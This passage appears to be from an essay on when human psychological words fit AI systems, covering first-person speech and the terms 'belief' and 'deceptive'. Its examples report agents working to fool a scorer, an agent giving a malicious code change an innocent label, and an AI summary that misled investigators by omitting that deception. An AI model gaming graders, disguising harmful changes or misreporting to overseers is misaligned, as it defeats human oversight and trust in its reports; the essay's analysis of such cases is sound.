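Developers seem to have a good deal of choice about how much their models use first-person speech. GPT 4.1 Mini used the first person in about one reply in eight, and Ishikawa and colleagues trained small models to speak about themselves in a cold, mechanical way. Bryson is therefore less convincing when she suggests that first-person speech is very hard to avoid because so much of the training text contains it. Ball notes that developers have little incentive to reduce it, since many users prefer a chatbot that sounds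 like a person.

However, avoiding human terms altogether would make some behaviour harder to understand. OpenAI's agents worked for days on ways to fool a scorer when they already had the answers. This makes little sense unless we add that they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Describing them as believing this also lets us predict that many would have submitted their answers and stopped if they had learned there was no such check. A description of only the text they generated would not support that prediction.

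Accepting the word "belief" doesn't commit us to other psychological words. An agent can have a belief about a scorer, in the sense that the belief predicts its actions, without fearing the scorer or feeling loyal to the agents that helped to fool it. Each of those claims needs its own evidence. Freire and colleagues recommend roughly this when they ask for descriptions tied to particular capacities.

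Mild language can mislead too. METR describes an agent that gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocent-sounding label. An AI system summarised the episode for the investigators without clearly saying that the label was deceptive, and they judged the summary substantially misleading. "Deceptive" is a human word, but readers can learn from it that the label was false and might have fooled somebody, whatever the agent felt, if anything.
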